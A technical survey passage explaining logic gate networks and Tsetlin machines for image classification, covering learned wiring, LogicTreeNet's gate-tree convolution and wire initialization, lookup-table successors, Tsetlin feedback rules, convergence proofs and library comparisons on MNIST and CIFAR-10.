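Fojcik and colleagues also raised τ as their networks grew, from 5 for 4,000 gates to 10 for 8,000 gates on MNIST, and up to 100 for their largest network on CIFAR-10. The 2022 paper instead recommends lowering τ when adding outputs, which looks like a mistake, because more outputs produce larger sums, and larger sums need a larger divisor.

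Brändle and colleagues also varied the number of outputs from 16,000 to 256,000 on artificial data and saw no significant effect on accuracy. With 2,000 classes, 32 outputs per class were enough to beat an ordinary network. By comparison, the largest CIFAR-10 network of 2022 had 102,400 per class. A class score may therefore need far fewer outputs than the early designs used, which would make it easier to examine, though the artificial data were deliberately simple.

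### Why random wiring fails on photographs

Edges and textures in a photograph come from differences between neighbouring pixels, and random wiring rarely connects neighbours. With three thresholds per colour value, a CIFAR-10 image has 9,216 input bits, of which a pixel's eight neighbours supply at most 72, so fewer than one in a hundred first-layer gates joins two adjacent pixels. The others might combine a pixel of sky in one corner with a pixel of fur in the middle, and the next layer combines two such results at random. Random wiring is less of a problem on MNIST, because almost any two pixels near the middle of its centred images carry some information about the digit.

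The networks easily fit their training images. The 384,000-gate network that Yousefi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 100 percent of the training images but only 50.72 percent of the test images. With so many combinations of scattered pixels available, some will match any set of training images by accident, and those matches don't help classify new ones.

Brändle and colleagues suggest another reason, that each output depends on too little of the image. Every gate has two inputs, so an output after six layers depends on at most 2⁶ = 64 input bits, about 0.7 percent of the 9,216. The small number of bits probably matters, but experiments with learned wiring suggest that which bits the gates receive matters more.

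### Learning the wires

Fojcik and colleagues choose wires in the same way that the 2022 method chooses functions. Each input of a gate starts as a weighted average of many candidate bits,

a = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + qₖxₖ,

where the x's are outputs of the previous layer (or input bits) and the q's are probabilities from another softmax. Gradient descent adjusts them together with the gate's function, and after training each input keeps only its most probable wire. The finished gate still has two inputs. The candidates can be all the bits in the previous layer or a random selection of them, such as 32.

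Both columns below come from the same training procedure, including the same altered copies of the training images, so the wiring accounts for the difference:

| Images | Gates | Layers | Random wires (%) | Learned wires (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 1 | 87.09 | 97.25 |
| MNIST | 4,000 | 1 | 90.16 | 97.96 |
| MNIST | 8,000 | 1 | 91.48 | 98.45 |
| MNIST | 32,000 | 2 | 96.43 | 98.95 |
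| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 1 | 44.08 | 55.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64,000 | 1 | 49.17 | 57.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256,000 | 2 | 54.76 | 60.98 |

The one-layer CIFAR-10 network with 64,000 gates slightly outperforms the 2022 network with 512,000 gates in several layers, even though each output of the one-layer network depends on only two input bits. Two well-chosen bits are evidently more useful to a gate than a larger number of random ones.

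These networks are small only after training. During training, the 8,000-gate MNIST network has 1,568 candidate wires per gate, or about 12.5 million wiring parameters, and the 64,000-gate CIFAR-10 network has about 2.75 billion. Larger networks did not fit in memory with every wire as a candidate, so the 256,000-gate network had only 32 candidates per input.

Networks with fully learned wiring also lost accuracy at first as layers were added. When Mommen and colleagues trained every wire with the usual step size of 0.01, MNIST accuracy fell from 98 percent with one layer to 45 percent with three and 15 percent with six. Increasing the step size tenfold helped most. They also applied the straight-through estimator to the wires, so that each forward pass uses one wire per gate input, and removed the "always 0" and "always 1" functions from all layers but the last, because a constant gate passes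 on no information about its inputs. With these changes, accuracy held steady up to ten layers. Their best result, 98.92 percent, came from a two-layer network of 16,000 gates that needed only the larger step size.

Learning the connections helps less as networks grow. Wang and colleagues, using their own method, raised MNIST accuracy from 97.16 to 97.95 percent with 48,000 gates and from 98.80 to 99.10 percent with 384,000. A very large randomly connected network presumably already contains many useful pairs of inputs by chance.

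Accuracy on photographs stays near 61 percent even when the network learns its wiring. Each wire leads to one fixed position, so gates that have learned to detect a cat's ear in the top left corner miss it when the cat sits a few pixels lower.

### The smallest networks that read digits

The smallest network reported to reach about 98 percent accuracy on MNIST appears to have 4,000 gates. It averaged 97.96 percent over ten runs, and Mommen and colleagues got 97.9 percent with the same number of gates. Both groups report 98.45 percent with 8,000 gates. In 2022, it took 48,000 gates to reach 97.69 percent.

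The comparison with the 2022 results somewhat overstates the newer networks' improvement. Fojcik and colleagues trained on ten distorted copies of every digit, and Mommen and colleagues report the highest test accuracy reached at any point during training. But the advantage over random wiring is far too large for either practice to explain.

Accuracy falls more when the network has far fewer than 4,000 gates. Mommen and colleagues got 97.0 percent with 2,000 gates and 95.6 percent with 1,000. Narrow networks also lose more accuracy at discretization, between 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points with 1,000 gates per layer, compared with at most 0.1 with 8,000.

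The gate counts also leave out the circuit that adds up the votes. When Fojcik and colleagues mapped the 4,000-gate network onto a reprogrammable chip, the whole classifier used 7,103 of the chip's lookup tables. The gates used 1,791 of these, and counting the votes used the other three-quarters.

The small network is much easier for a person to follow. At one gate per second, a person could replay one of its decisions in about 67 minutes, compared with more than 13 hours for the 48,000-gate network. Having a single layer helps even more than having fewer gates, because every gate takes its inputs directly from the image. Each gate is therefore a statement about two particular pixels, such as "ink here and no ink there", and each digit's score is the number of its 400 statements that are true.

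Those scores also have simple formulas. Every gate in the table of smooth gates, and every negation, is a whole-number combination of 1, a, b and ab. A sum of 400 gates is therefore a constant plus whole-number multiples of the pixels involved and of at most 400 products of two pixels. This makes the 4,000-gate classifier close to linear, and its complete formula for the digit 7 would fit on a few printed pages.

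## Adding convolution to logic gate networks

Gates with fixed wires miss a pattern when it appears in a different part of the image, so in 2024 Petersen and colleagues added the sliding kernels of convolutional neural networks to logic gate networks. Their design, LogicTreeNet, raised the accuracy of logic gate networks on CIFAR-10 from about 62 percent to 86.29 percent.

### A tree of gates as the kernel

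A LogicTreeNet kernel is a small binary tree of gates instead of a grid of weights. A tree of depth 2 has three gates and four input bits:

output = f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄))

The four bits come from a small window (3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10). The choice of bits is random and fixed before training. Training determines the functions f₁, f₂ and f₃, using the same softmax over sixteen gates as in the 2022 networks. The window slides across the image, and the tree keeps the same wiring and functions at every position.

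Take a one-bit image with three identical rows, each reading 0 1 1 0 0, so that it shows a vertical stroke two pixels wide. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are the middle and right pixels in the top row of the window, and a₃ and a₄ are the middle and right pixels in its bottom row. If training has chosen "a₁ AND NOT a₂" for f₁, "a₃ AND NOT a₄" for f₂ and AND for f₃, two neighbouring positions give:

| Image columns in the window | a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ | f₁ | f₂ | Output f₃ |
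|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This kernel detects the right-hand edge of a stroke. If the stroke moves one column to the right, so does the 1, and the network needs no extra gates to detect the edge in its new position.

LogicTreeNet's kernels have depth 3, with seven gates and eight inputs. On CIFAR-10, a first-layer kernel is applied at 1,024 positions, so its seven gates become 7,168 in the finished circuit. Training chooses only seven functions, however, using data from every position in every training image. This may be why Petersen and colleagues saw no noticeable overfitting, which is severe in randomly wired networks.

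### Pooling with OR gates

After each layer of kernels, LogicTreeNet divides the results into 2×2 blocks and takes the OR of the four bits in each block. The pooled bit is 1 if the pattern occurs at any of those four positions, so a shift of one pixel often leaves it unchanged. Training does not alter these OR gates.

During training the four values are fractions, and the smooth version of OR is their maximum. For 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 it gives 0.7, whereas treating them as independent probabilities would give 0.87. The maximum is quicker to compute, and the gradient passes back only through the largest value.

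An OR of four bits is 1 more often than any one of them, so repeated pooling could fill the maps with 1s. Petersen and colleagues checked this in the second block of a network, where pooling raised the average value from 50 to 66.5 percent at the start of training. The kernels soon began to output fewer 1s, and the average after pooling fell to the level of a network without pooling.

### The full network

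The CIFAR-10 design repeats this block of trees and pooling four times, which shrinks the map from 32×32 to 2×2. The four blocks have k, 4k, 16k and 32k kernels, where k sets the size of the whole network. Three randomly wired layers and a group sum then produce the class scores. Each block has three layers of trainable gates and two layers of ORs, so the network has 4 × 5 + 3 = 23 layers, 15 of them trainable.

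Published gate counts include every copy of a kernel, which makes these networks look more varied than they are. The second-smallest design, with k = 256, has 13,568 kernels containing about 95,000 gates. Repeating them across the image gives 6.4 million gates, and the last three layers add another 573,000. Someone inspecting the network would need to read each kernel only once, but would have to read every gate in the last three layers because none of them are repeated.

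### Starting every gate as a wire

The 2022 networks initialized each gate's sixteen parameters at random, which doesn't work at this depth. Each gate multiplies the gradient by between 0.1 and 0.2, so at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of it remains after 15 trainable layers. The values passed forward also drift toward 0.5, where they carry no information about the image.

Conventional deep networks deal with this through residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Bits can't be added in this way and remain bits, so Petersen and colleagues changed the starting point instead. In their "residual initialization", every gate begins as something close to a wire that passes on its first input. They set the parameter for that function to 5 and the other fifteen to 0. The softmax then gives the wire a probability of

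e⁵ / (e⁵ + 15) = 148.4 / 163.4 ≈ 0.908,

and each of the other functions about 0.006.

The effect on the gradient follows from a little algebra. A smooth function and its negation add up to 1, so all sixteen functions add up to 8, and the fifteen other than the wire add up to 8 − a. The output of a new gate is therefore

0.908a + 0.0061(8 − a) ≈ 0.049 + 0.902a.

A small change in the first input changes the output by 0.902 times as much. Over 15 trainable layers, this leaves 0.902¹⁵ ≈ 0.21 of the gradient, instead of less than a ten-billionth. Pooling does not shrink the gradient further, because it passes the full gradient back to the largest value.

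At first, each gate's second input has no effect on its output, so each tree copies one of its eight input bits. But the other fifteen functions have small probabilities, and gradient descent can raise one of them wherever a different function would lower the loss. Many gates still pass on their first input unchanged when training ends. They add no gates to the finished circuit, because a program can remove them and join the connections on either side.

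Deeper networks need a larger starting value. With a value of 2, each gate passes on only 0.29 of the gradient, which was enough to train a shallower MNIST network but not the CIFAR-10 network. With 1.5, even the MNIST network reached only 13 percent accuracy.

Starting the gates as wires does not guarantee that even deeper networks will train well, because training can replace the wires and remove the clear path through the network.

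### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Petersen and colleagues trained five sizes on CIFAR-10. All of these accuracies are for the final networks of real gates:

| Size | Gates | Accuracy (%) | Colour input | Neural network as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.40 million | 60.38 | 3 thresholds | no |
| M | 3.08 million | 71.01 | 3 thresholds | no |
| B | 16.0 million | 80.17 | finer, with fixed edge detectors | yes |
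| L | 28.9 million | 84.99 | finer, with fixed edge detectors | yes |
| G | 61.0 million | 86.29 | finer, with fixed edge detectors | yes |

Size M gives the clearest evidence that convolution helps. It uses the same three thresholds as the smaller 2022 networks and was trained without a teacher, yet it beats the largest 2022 network, which had 5.12 million gates, by almost nine percentage points. At size S the advantage is much smaller. From L to G, the number of gates doubled but accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

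Wang and colleagues retrained the two smaller sizes, S and M, and got 59.79 and 71.37 percent, which supports the original results. They left out the three larger sizes, arguing that networks with floating-point feature detectors are not Boolean networks. That seems too strict, since the detectors end up as gates.

The MNIST version has three blocks instead of four. It reached 98.46 percent accuracy with 147,000 gates, 99.23 percent with 566,000 and 99.35 percent with 1.27 million. The random wiring affects the accuracy of small networks, so Petersen and colleagues trained several and picked one using held-out training images. The smallest networks averaged 98.21 percent before this selection.

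Almost half the gates in the final circuit for the largest MNIST network only add up its output bits. The network had 3.2 million gates during training, and removing wires, constants and other redundancies left 697,758. Adding up the 81,920 output bits takes about seven gates per bit, or roughly 573,000 more.

### What each part contributes

To measure the contribution of each part, Petersen and colleagues retrained the 84.99 percent network with one thing changed at a time:

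| Change | Accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start instead of wires | 76.18 | 8.81 |
| Trees of depth 1 in all four blocks | 80.98 | 4.01 |
| No OR pooling | 81.45 | 3.54 |
| Trees of depth 2 in all four blocks | 83.32 | 1.67 |
| Each tree takes inputs from 8 channels instead of 2 | 83.53 | 1.46 |
| No weight decay | 83.94 | 1.05 |

The wire start matters most, as the gradient calculation suggests. Without it, training was unstable and did not converge, so it is perhaps surprising that the network still reached 76 percent.

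Without pooling, the network uses the kernel's result at only one position in each 2×2 block, so it loses both the tolerance for small shifts and three-quarters of the positions where a kernel could detect its pattern. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

A tree of depth 1 is a single gate, so each kernel depends on two randomly chosen bits instead of eight. Accuracy rises with each increase in depth, but by less each time. The deeper networks also have more gates to train, so part of the gain may come from their size. Petersen and colleagues briefly tried depth 4 and found no improvement relative to the number of gates.

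A channel is one map of bits, such as "red above 0.5" at every pixel. Wang and colleagues also found that their networks did better when each kernel was limited to one channel, reaching 69.46 percent compared with 64.90 percent when kernels had access to all channels. This is surprising, because access to more channels ought to help. They suspect the cause is thermometer encoding, which leaves many channels nearly empty or nearly identical. As evidence for this, the restriction did not help on MNIST, where the input is a single channel.

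The table doesn't show how the large networks perform without the teacher or how they perform without the edge detectors. Nobody appears to have trained either version, so it is unknown how much of the 86.29 percent comes from the convolutional design.

### Single gates with learned wires

Wang and colleagues show that a kernel mostly needs good inputs, although the loss from depth-1 trees seems to show that it needs several gates. Each of their kernels is one gate, but during training it is a mixture of sixteen candidates, each with its own function and pair of bits from the window. When one candidate dominates, the method replaces the other fifteen with new random ones and continues training. If no candidate stands out, it replaces them all. This lets the method test many pairs of bits before choosing one for the kernel.

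With this method and three thresholds per colour, their largest network reached 72.56 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1.08 million operations. In their rerun, LogicTreeNet M reached 71.37 percent with 3.66 million operations, so in this range the newer design is smaller and slightly more accurate.

Their claim of up to 47 times fewer operations comes from MNIST and is exaggerated. It compares a network that uses 130,000 operations and reaches 99.31 percent accuracy with a rerun of the largest MNIST LogicTreeNet that uses 6.2 million. The 2024 paper lists a width of k = 1,024 for that LogicTreeNet, which matches the size of the rerun, but the paper's gate count of 697,758 exactly fits a width of 256. The rerun was therefore probably four times too wide. Compared with the original network, the saving is still substantial, at about fivefold.

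Adding more tree kernels has been less successful. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* reports that accuracy levels off as a layer gets wider, because the kernels become more alike. The paper compares two kernels by counting the rows in which the truth tables of their corresponding gates differ. The average difference fell from 3.05 rows with 128 first-layer kernels to 1.86 with 512. This measure ignores wiring, so two kernels with the same gates but different input pixels count as identical. Some of the apparent redundancy may therefore be harmless.

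The paper's remedy is to divide the first level of gates into groups and add a small logic circuit that chooses one group for each image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 68.56 to 70.28 percent. A circuit that chose at random, without any training, gave 69.35 percent, so learning which group to use accounts for about half the gain. Adding more layers did not help.

### Later networks on CIFAR-10

No convolutional network built only from gates or lookup tables and trained from scratch appears to have beaten 86.29 percent, or matched it with fewer than 61 million gates. A lookup table generalises a gate by storing one output for every combination of its inputs. A two-input gate is therefore a table with four entries, and a six-input table has 64. Programmable chips consist largely of lookup tables, and much of the recent work uses them in place of gates.

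*FPGN* (Liang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reached 82.9 percent with a convolutional network of 2.46 million six-input tables, and a variant that represents values with several bits reached 84.42 percent. *ConvLUT* (Andronic, Weng and colleagues, 2026) joins tables into trees, much as LogicTreeNet does with gates, and reached 80.08 percent with 2.13 million tables on the chip. It also replaces fixed pooling with tables that learn how to combine the positions in a map, which beat both maximum and average pooling in the paper's tests.

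The one clear improvement in accuracy comes from *ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026), which instead starts with a trained convolutional neural network and converts it one layer at a time. Trees of four-input tables replace each grid of weights, and training adjusts the tables to reproduce the output of the layer they replace. The neural network also determines the wiring, since each tree takes most of its inputs from the bits that best predict the original layer's output. The best converted network reached 95.66 percent accuracy.

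Their comparison also estimates the cost of each design as the number of two-input gate operations needed for one image:

| Network | How it was made | Accuracy (%) | Gate operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andronic and colleagues, largest | trained from scratch | 80.08 | 21–43 million |
| Liang and colleagues | trained from scratch | 82.9 | 0.6–2.4 billion |
| LogicTreeNet G | trained from scratch, with a teacher | 86.29 | 61 million |
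| ResoLUT, compact version | converted from a neural network | 90.04 | 0.67 billion |
| ResoLUT, largest version | converted from a neural network | 95.66 | 25 billion |

Even the compact ResoLUT network uses 11 times as many gate operations as LogicTreeNet G. It also only loosely fits the definition of a logic gate network, because its layers pass on whole numbers instead of single bits. Each layer counts the 1s from its trees, rescales the count and adds it to a running total, which the next layer compares with fixed thresholds. A computer can still retrace every step exactly, but a person doing the same would have to follow sums as well as truth tables.

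Those running totals matter less than the wiring. In a test on one eight-layer network, Fojcik and colleagues reduced the totals to three bits and lost no accuracy after brief retraining, while reducing them to one bit lowered accuracy by 4.85 percentage points. Choosing the trees' inputs at random, as LogicTreeNet does, lowered it by 15.6 points.

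## Training a Tsetlin machine by reward and penalty

A Tsetlin machine uses real Boolean clauses throughout training, whereas a logic gate network trains as a relaxation and is converted to real gates afterwards. Each literal in each clause of a Tsetlin machine has a small integer counter, which training moves up or down by one. The machine loses no accuracy to discretization because it doesn't need that step.

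### One counter for each literal

The counter is a Tsetlin automaton with states numbered from 1 to 2N. In states 1 to N, it excludes its literal from the clause, and in states N + 1 to 2N, it includes the literal. A reward moves the automaton one state further from the middle, which strengthens its current choice. A penalty moves it one state toward the middle or across it. With N = 4, an automaton in state 5 includes its literal, and a single penalty takes it to state 4, where it excludes the literal. From state 8, it takes four penalties to exclude the literal, so a few misleading images rarely overturn a choice that many earlier images supported.

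A reward for including a literal and a penalty for excluding it both raise the automaton's state number. Training is therefore simpler to describe as moving automata up, toward inclusion, or down, toward exclusion.

Each clause has one automaton per literal, or 1,568 automata for a one-bit MNIST digit. Granmo starts each automaton at random in state N or N + 1. About half the literals are then in the clause, including both the pixel and its negation for many pixels, so the clause is false for every image. Training has to remove most of these literals before the clause can match any image.

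The MNIST set-up with 2,000 clauses per class has about 31 million automata, which take 30 MiB at one byte each. The trained machine needs only one bit per automaton, because classification depends only on which literals each clause includes.

### Three kinds of feedback

This table gives the rules for a clause that votes for a class:

| Feedback | Image is in the class | Clause | Automata that can move | Direction | Probability |
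|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type Ia | yes | true | those with true literals | up | (s − 1)/s, or 1 |
| Type Ib | yes | true | those with false literals | down | 1/s |
| Type Ib | yes | false | all | down | 1/s |
| Type II | no | true | those with false literals | up | 1 |

Type Ia feedback makes a clause more specific by adding details of an image that it already matches. Type Ib makes a clause shorter by removing literals at random until it matches more images. Type II makes a clause more discriminating when it wrongly matches an image from another class, by pushing literals that are false for that image toward inclusion. Once one of these literals is included, the clause no longer matches the image. If the clause is already false for an image from another class, Type II changes nothing.

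Clauses that vote against the class get Type I feedback on images from outside the class and Type II feedback on images in it, the reverse of clauses that vote for it.

The user sets s, which is at least 1. With s = 10, an automaton due for Type Ib feedback moves one time in ten. The original rule gives Type Ia feedback a probability of (s − 1)/s, but Granmo found that raising this probability to 1 improves accuracy on some data, and used that setting for MNIST. An empty clause counts as true during training, so that feedback can add literals to it, and as false during classification.

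Some later accounts give the three operations more memorable names. In *Coalesced Multi-Output Tsetlin Machines with Clause Sharing*, Glimsdal and Granmo (2021) call them memorize, forget and invalidate. In *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines*, Granmo (2022) calls them Recognize, Erase and Reject.

The 2×2 images of vertical and horizontal strokes show how feedback changes a clause. Pixels a and b form the top row, c and d the bottom row, and the clause votes for "upright". The table tracks the automata for a, b and c. With N = 4, each automaton includes its literal in the clause from state 5 upward. The clause's other five automata stay in states 1 to 4, which exclude their literals.

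| Image | Upright | Clause before | Feedback | a | b | c | Clause after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 6 | 5 | 3 | a AND b |
| Left column | yes | false | Type Ib | 6 | 4 | 3 | a |
| Left column | yes | true | Type Ia | 7 | 4 | 4 | a |
| Top row | no | true | Type II | 7 | 4 | 5 | a AND c |

Pixel b is white in the first image, so the clause "a AND b" is false. Each automaton then has a 1/s chance of moving down, and in this run only the one for b does, which shortens the clause to "a". The shortened clause matches the second image. Pixels a and c are black there, so their automata move up. The automaton for b again has a 1/s chance of moving down, but this time it doesn't move.

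The third image is a horizontal stroke, and the clause "a" wrongly matches it. Pixel c is white in this image, so adding the literal c would stop the match. Its automaton moves up, and c enters the clause. The literal b is true, so adding it would not stop the match, and its automaton does not move. The clause is now "a AND c", the template for a black left column.

### Selecting clauses by the class sum

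If every clause received feedback on every image, most clauses of a class would learn its commonest patterns and leave the rarer ones uncovered. A Tsetlin machine avoids this by selecting clauses at random, with a probability that depends on the class sum v and a target T. The rule treats any v above T as T, and any v below −T as −T. The probability that a clause gets feedback is then

(T − v)/2T if the image is in the class, and (T + v)/2T if it is not.

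Suppose T = 4 and a class has ten clauses voting for it and ten against. If five of the clauses for the class and three of those against it are true for an image, then v = 5 − 3 = 2. If the image is in the class, each clause voting for the class gets Type I feedback with probability (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25. If the image is not in the class, the positive sum is a mistake, and each of those clauses gets Type II feedback with probability (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75. The clauses voting against the class get the opposite type of feedback with the same probabilities.

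Once the sum for an image's own class reaches T, the image no longer changes that class's clauses. Feedback then goes to images with too few votes, and the clauses gradually spread over different patterns. T therefore has a similar role to the temperature in a logic gate network.

With ten classes, each training image updates only two of them. The machine trains the correct class as "yes" and one other class, picked at random, as "no". If the classes are equally common, each gets about as many "yes" images as "no" images.

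### Choosing s, T and the number of clauses

The value of s determines how specific the clauses become. Take one literal, and let q be the share of the class's images for which both the clause and the literal are true. Under the original rule, Type I feedback moves the automaton up with probability (s − 1)/s on those images and down with probability 1/s on the rest. The average movement per image is

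q(s − 1)/s − (1 − q)/s = q − 1/s.

A literal therefore tends to enter a clause if the clause would still match more than 1/s of the class's images after the literal is added. With s = 10, clauses tend to grow until each matches about a tenth of the class's images. This is approximate because it ignores Type II feedback and the extra feedback that images with few votes get.

Granmo tested different values of s on Noisy XOR, the puzzle with 12 input bits and 40 percent wrong labels. Accuracy rose with s up to a point and then fell gradually, and he chose 3.9. The formula may explain why this value works. Suppose a clause already contains x₀, and the correct rule is "x₀ AND NOT x₁". Adding NOT x₁ makes the clause match 30 percent of the examples labelled 1. Adding one of the ten irrelevant bits gives 25 percent, and adding x₁ gives 20 percent. The threshold is 1/s, which is 25.6 percent when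 s = 3.9, so only the correct literal passes. With s = 3 the correct literal would also fail, and with s = 10 all of them would pass.

The best value of s varies widely between problems. Granmo used 3 for two small datasets of flowers and digits, 10 for MNIST and 40 for board-game positions. All clauses in a machine share the same s, so if a problem has a few very specific patterns, the machine has to learn the broad patterns in fine detail too. He suggested giving clauses different values.

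A higher T makes more clauses learn each pattern, so the vote depends less on any one of them, but it also requires more clauses. If T is too high for the number of clauses, the class sums never reach it and the automata never stop changing state. On MNIST, increasing both T and the number of clauses made training faster and steadier and the result more accurate, but required more computation. Granmo recommends trying several numbers of clauses, as with the width of a neural network layer.

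### Weighted and shared clauses

Many clauses in a plain machine are near-copies of each other, because reaching T takes many votes. Granmo and colleagues give each clause a whole-number weight, so one clause can replace several copies. Each weight starts at 1 and never falls below 1. When the clause is true, Type I feedback raises its weight by 1 and Type II feedback lowers it by 1. The automata move as they do without weights.

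Weighted machines need a much higher T because their sums are larger. One standard MNIST set-up with 2,000 clauses per class uses T = 50 without weights and T = 5,000 with them.

Duplication also occurs because each class has its own clauses. A curve that helps to identify both a 3 and an 8 needs a separate clause for each digit. Glimsdal and Granmo's coalesced Tsetlin machine has one pool of clauses for all classes, and each clause has a weight for every class. A clause votes for a class if its weight for that class is positive and against it if the weight is negative. When a selected clause is true, its weight for a class rises by 1 if the image is in that class and falls by 1 if it is not.

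Sharing helps most when there are few clauses. Glimsdal and Granmo tested it with clauses that slide over the image. With 50 clauses per class, MNIST accuracy rose from 97.86 percent for a weighted machine to 98.33 percent for the coalesced one. With 2,000 or more, the two were about equal. The largest gain, from 71.99 to 89.66 percent, was on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a collection of cursive Japanese characters. (The paper's abstract attributes this gain to Fashion-MNIST, but the results tables do not.)

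Sharing clauses also helped when one class had few examples. Removing 90 percent of the positive reviews from a film review dataset lowered accuracy by 30.5 points with separate clauses and by 2.8 points with shared ones.

A shared clause is harder for a reader to interpret because it does not belong to any one class, and its meaning depends on ten weights as well as its literals.

### What is proved about convergence

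A Tsetlin machine has converged when its automata stop moving for good. Granmo argued in 2018 that training leads to the best possible formula with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but only sketched a proof. *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions* (Zhang, Jiao and Granmo, 2026) gives full proofs for simple Boolean functions. The proofs cover only clauses that vote for a class, and assume unlimited training time in which every kind of example keeps appearing.

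With correct labels, a Tsetlin machine trained on AND converges with probability 1. One trained on OR or XOR also does if T is at most half the number of clauses. OR is true for 01, 10 and 11, and a clause with a single literal can cover two of these, so two groups of T clauses are enough to cover all three. In an experiment with seven clauses, a machine trained on OR stopped changing after a few passes through the data when T was 3. When T was 4, it never stopped changing, but at least two clauses still covered each pattern, so a machine can give correct answers without converging.

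A Tsetlin machine can converge despite irrelevant input bits, but not when some labels are wrong, because the same input then keeps triggering both Type I and Type II feedback. It can still learn the right function, as it did in 99 percent of 200 runs on XOR with ten irrelevant bits and 40 percent wrong labels.

Reading clauses one at a time can be misleading, as one experiment with an irrelevant bit showed. A machine with five clauses learned "a AND b" while a third bit, c, varied at random. It ended with two clauses "a AND b AND c" and two clauses "a AND b AND NOT c". Their combined output does not depend on c, but any one of them read alone suggests that c matters. A machine with only one clause learned "a AND b".

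Zhang and colleagues extend the results to any number of input bits. When several patterns belong to the class, they require T to be at most m/e, where m is the number of clauses and e is the number of groups of patterns that share a 1 in some position. This condition seems too weak. For example, one function of three bits is true only for 100, 010, 001 and 111. By their definition, 100 and 111 can form one group, which leaves three groups, so three clauses with T = 1 should be enough. But any clause that is true for both 100 and 111 is also true for 110, where the function is false, so the function needs four clauses.

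They also describe the general results as capturing how Tsetlin machines operate in real applications, which is too strong a claim for images. A one-bit MNIST image can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, and the training set contains at most 60,000 of them. The condition on T can't be checked, because nobody knows how many groups of patterns make up a handwritten 7. With 2,000 clauses voting for each digit and T = 50, as in Granmo's MNIST experiment, the condition would allow 40 groups. Above all, the proofs assume that every pattern appears in training, whereas an image classifier has to label images that were not in its training set.

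### Training in batches

The original algorithm updates the automata after every image, which makes poor use of a graphics processor. The *torchtsetlin* library of Thambawita and colleagues processes images in batches. It evaluates every clause on every image in the batch, then selects clauses for feedback separately for each image. It then counts each automaton's chances to move up or down, draws the number of moves at random, and applies them all at once. If 12 images each give an automaton a 1/10 chance of moving down, the library makes one binomial draw for 12 trials instead of 12 separate draws.

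With one image per batch, this is exactly the original algorithm. Larger batches only approximate it, because every image is evaluated against the clauses as they were at the start of the batch. Several images can then trigger the same correction when one would have been enough, and T cannot stop feedback until the next batch. To reduce this problem, Type II feedback is limited so that it cannot push an automaton past the first state that includes its literal.

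Flat MNIST machines, whose clauses test fixed pixel positions, tolerated batches of up to 512 images. With batches of 1,024, their accuracy fell to between 71 and 81 percent. A small machine with 40 clauses per class, trained on a noisy XOR task with 4×4 images, was more sensitive to batch size. Its accuracy stayed at about 99.6 percent with batches of up to 50, but fell to 92.5 percent with 100 and 60.5 percent with 500. The library's documentation recommends batches of 16 to 64.

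On a graphics processor, *torchtsetlin* takes 0.79 seconds for one pass through MNIST with batches of 100, compared with 3.44 seconds for the fastest older library. On an ordinary processor, it takes 69.6 seconds with 16 threads, while an older library written in C takes 9.3 seconds with one.

### Six libraries compared

Thambawita and colleagues compared their library with five others. To avoid favouring their own, they fixed the plan in advance and took all ten benchmarks from earlier libraries or the papers behind them. They used the published settings without tuning, and recorded accuracy after the final pass through the data, even if an earlier pass had done better. These are the results in percent for flat MNIST machines with 2,000 clauses per class:

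| Library | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| pyTsetlinMachine | 98.02 | 98.12 |
| pyTsetlinMachineParallel | 98.08 | 98.07 |
| PyTsetlinMachineCUDA | 98.21 | 98.11 |
| tmu | 97.97 | 98.17 |
| green-tsetlin | 98.05 | 10.49 |
| torchtsetlin, batches of 32 | 97.90 | 98.15 |

The weighted green-tsetlin machine reached 97.5 percent accuracy by the sixth pass, then fell to roughly chance. The same library finished Noisy XOR at 54.94 percent, while all the others reached 100 percent. Green-tsetlin initializes the automata differently from the other libraries and shares clauses between classes, but the comparison does not establish which difference caused the failures, and each result comes from a single run. By default, green-tsetlin also restores the machine from its best pass, which the comparison's rules did not allow.

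PyTsetlinMachineCUDA had a milder problem on film reviews. Its accuracy peaked near 88 percent but fluctuated between passes in all five runs, and averaged 81.27 percent at the end. It is therefore safer to monitor a Tsetlin machine's accuracy on held-out images and keep the best version than to assume that the last one is good.

Apart from the collapse, the flat Tsetlin machines in the table reach about 98 percent accuracy on MNIST. This agrees with Granmo's original average of 98.2 percent over 50 runs, with 4,000 clauses per class. The 2019 convolutional paper gives 98.5 percent for the original machine, which looks slightly too high.

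Adding clauses does not seem to raise this figure. Thambawita and colleagues also trained flat machines with 1,000 to 64,000 clauses per class, and the best reached 98.11 percent. A logic gate network with learned wiring reaches about the same accuracy with 4,000 gates in total. Flat clauses probably miss a pattern that has moved, as gates with fixed wires do.

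## Convolutional Tsetlin machines and ensembles on colour images

In 2019, Granmo and colleagues handled shifted patterns by having each clause slide a small window over the image. This raised MNIST accuracy from about 98 to 99.3 percent. Photographs were much harder to classify, and sliding clauses at first reached only about 61 percent on CIFAR-10. The best Tsetlin result so far, 82.8 percent, comes from an ensemble of 22 separately trained machines with about 14 million clauses in total.

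### Sliding a clause over an image

On MNIST, the window is 10×10 pixels and moves one pixel at a time. It fits in 28 − 10 + 1 = 19 positions across and 19 down, so each image has 361 patches. The machine tests every clause on every patch and takes the OR of each clause's 361 results. A clause that matches any patch votes once, with its usual weight, no matter how many patches it matches.

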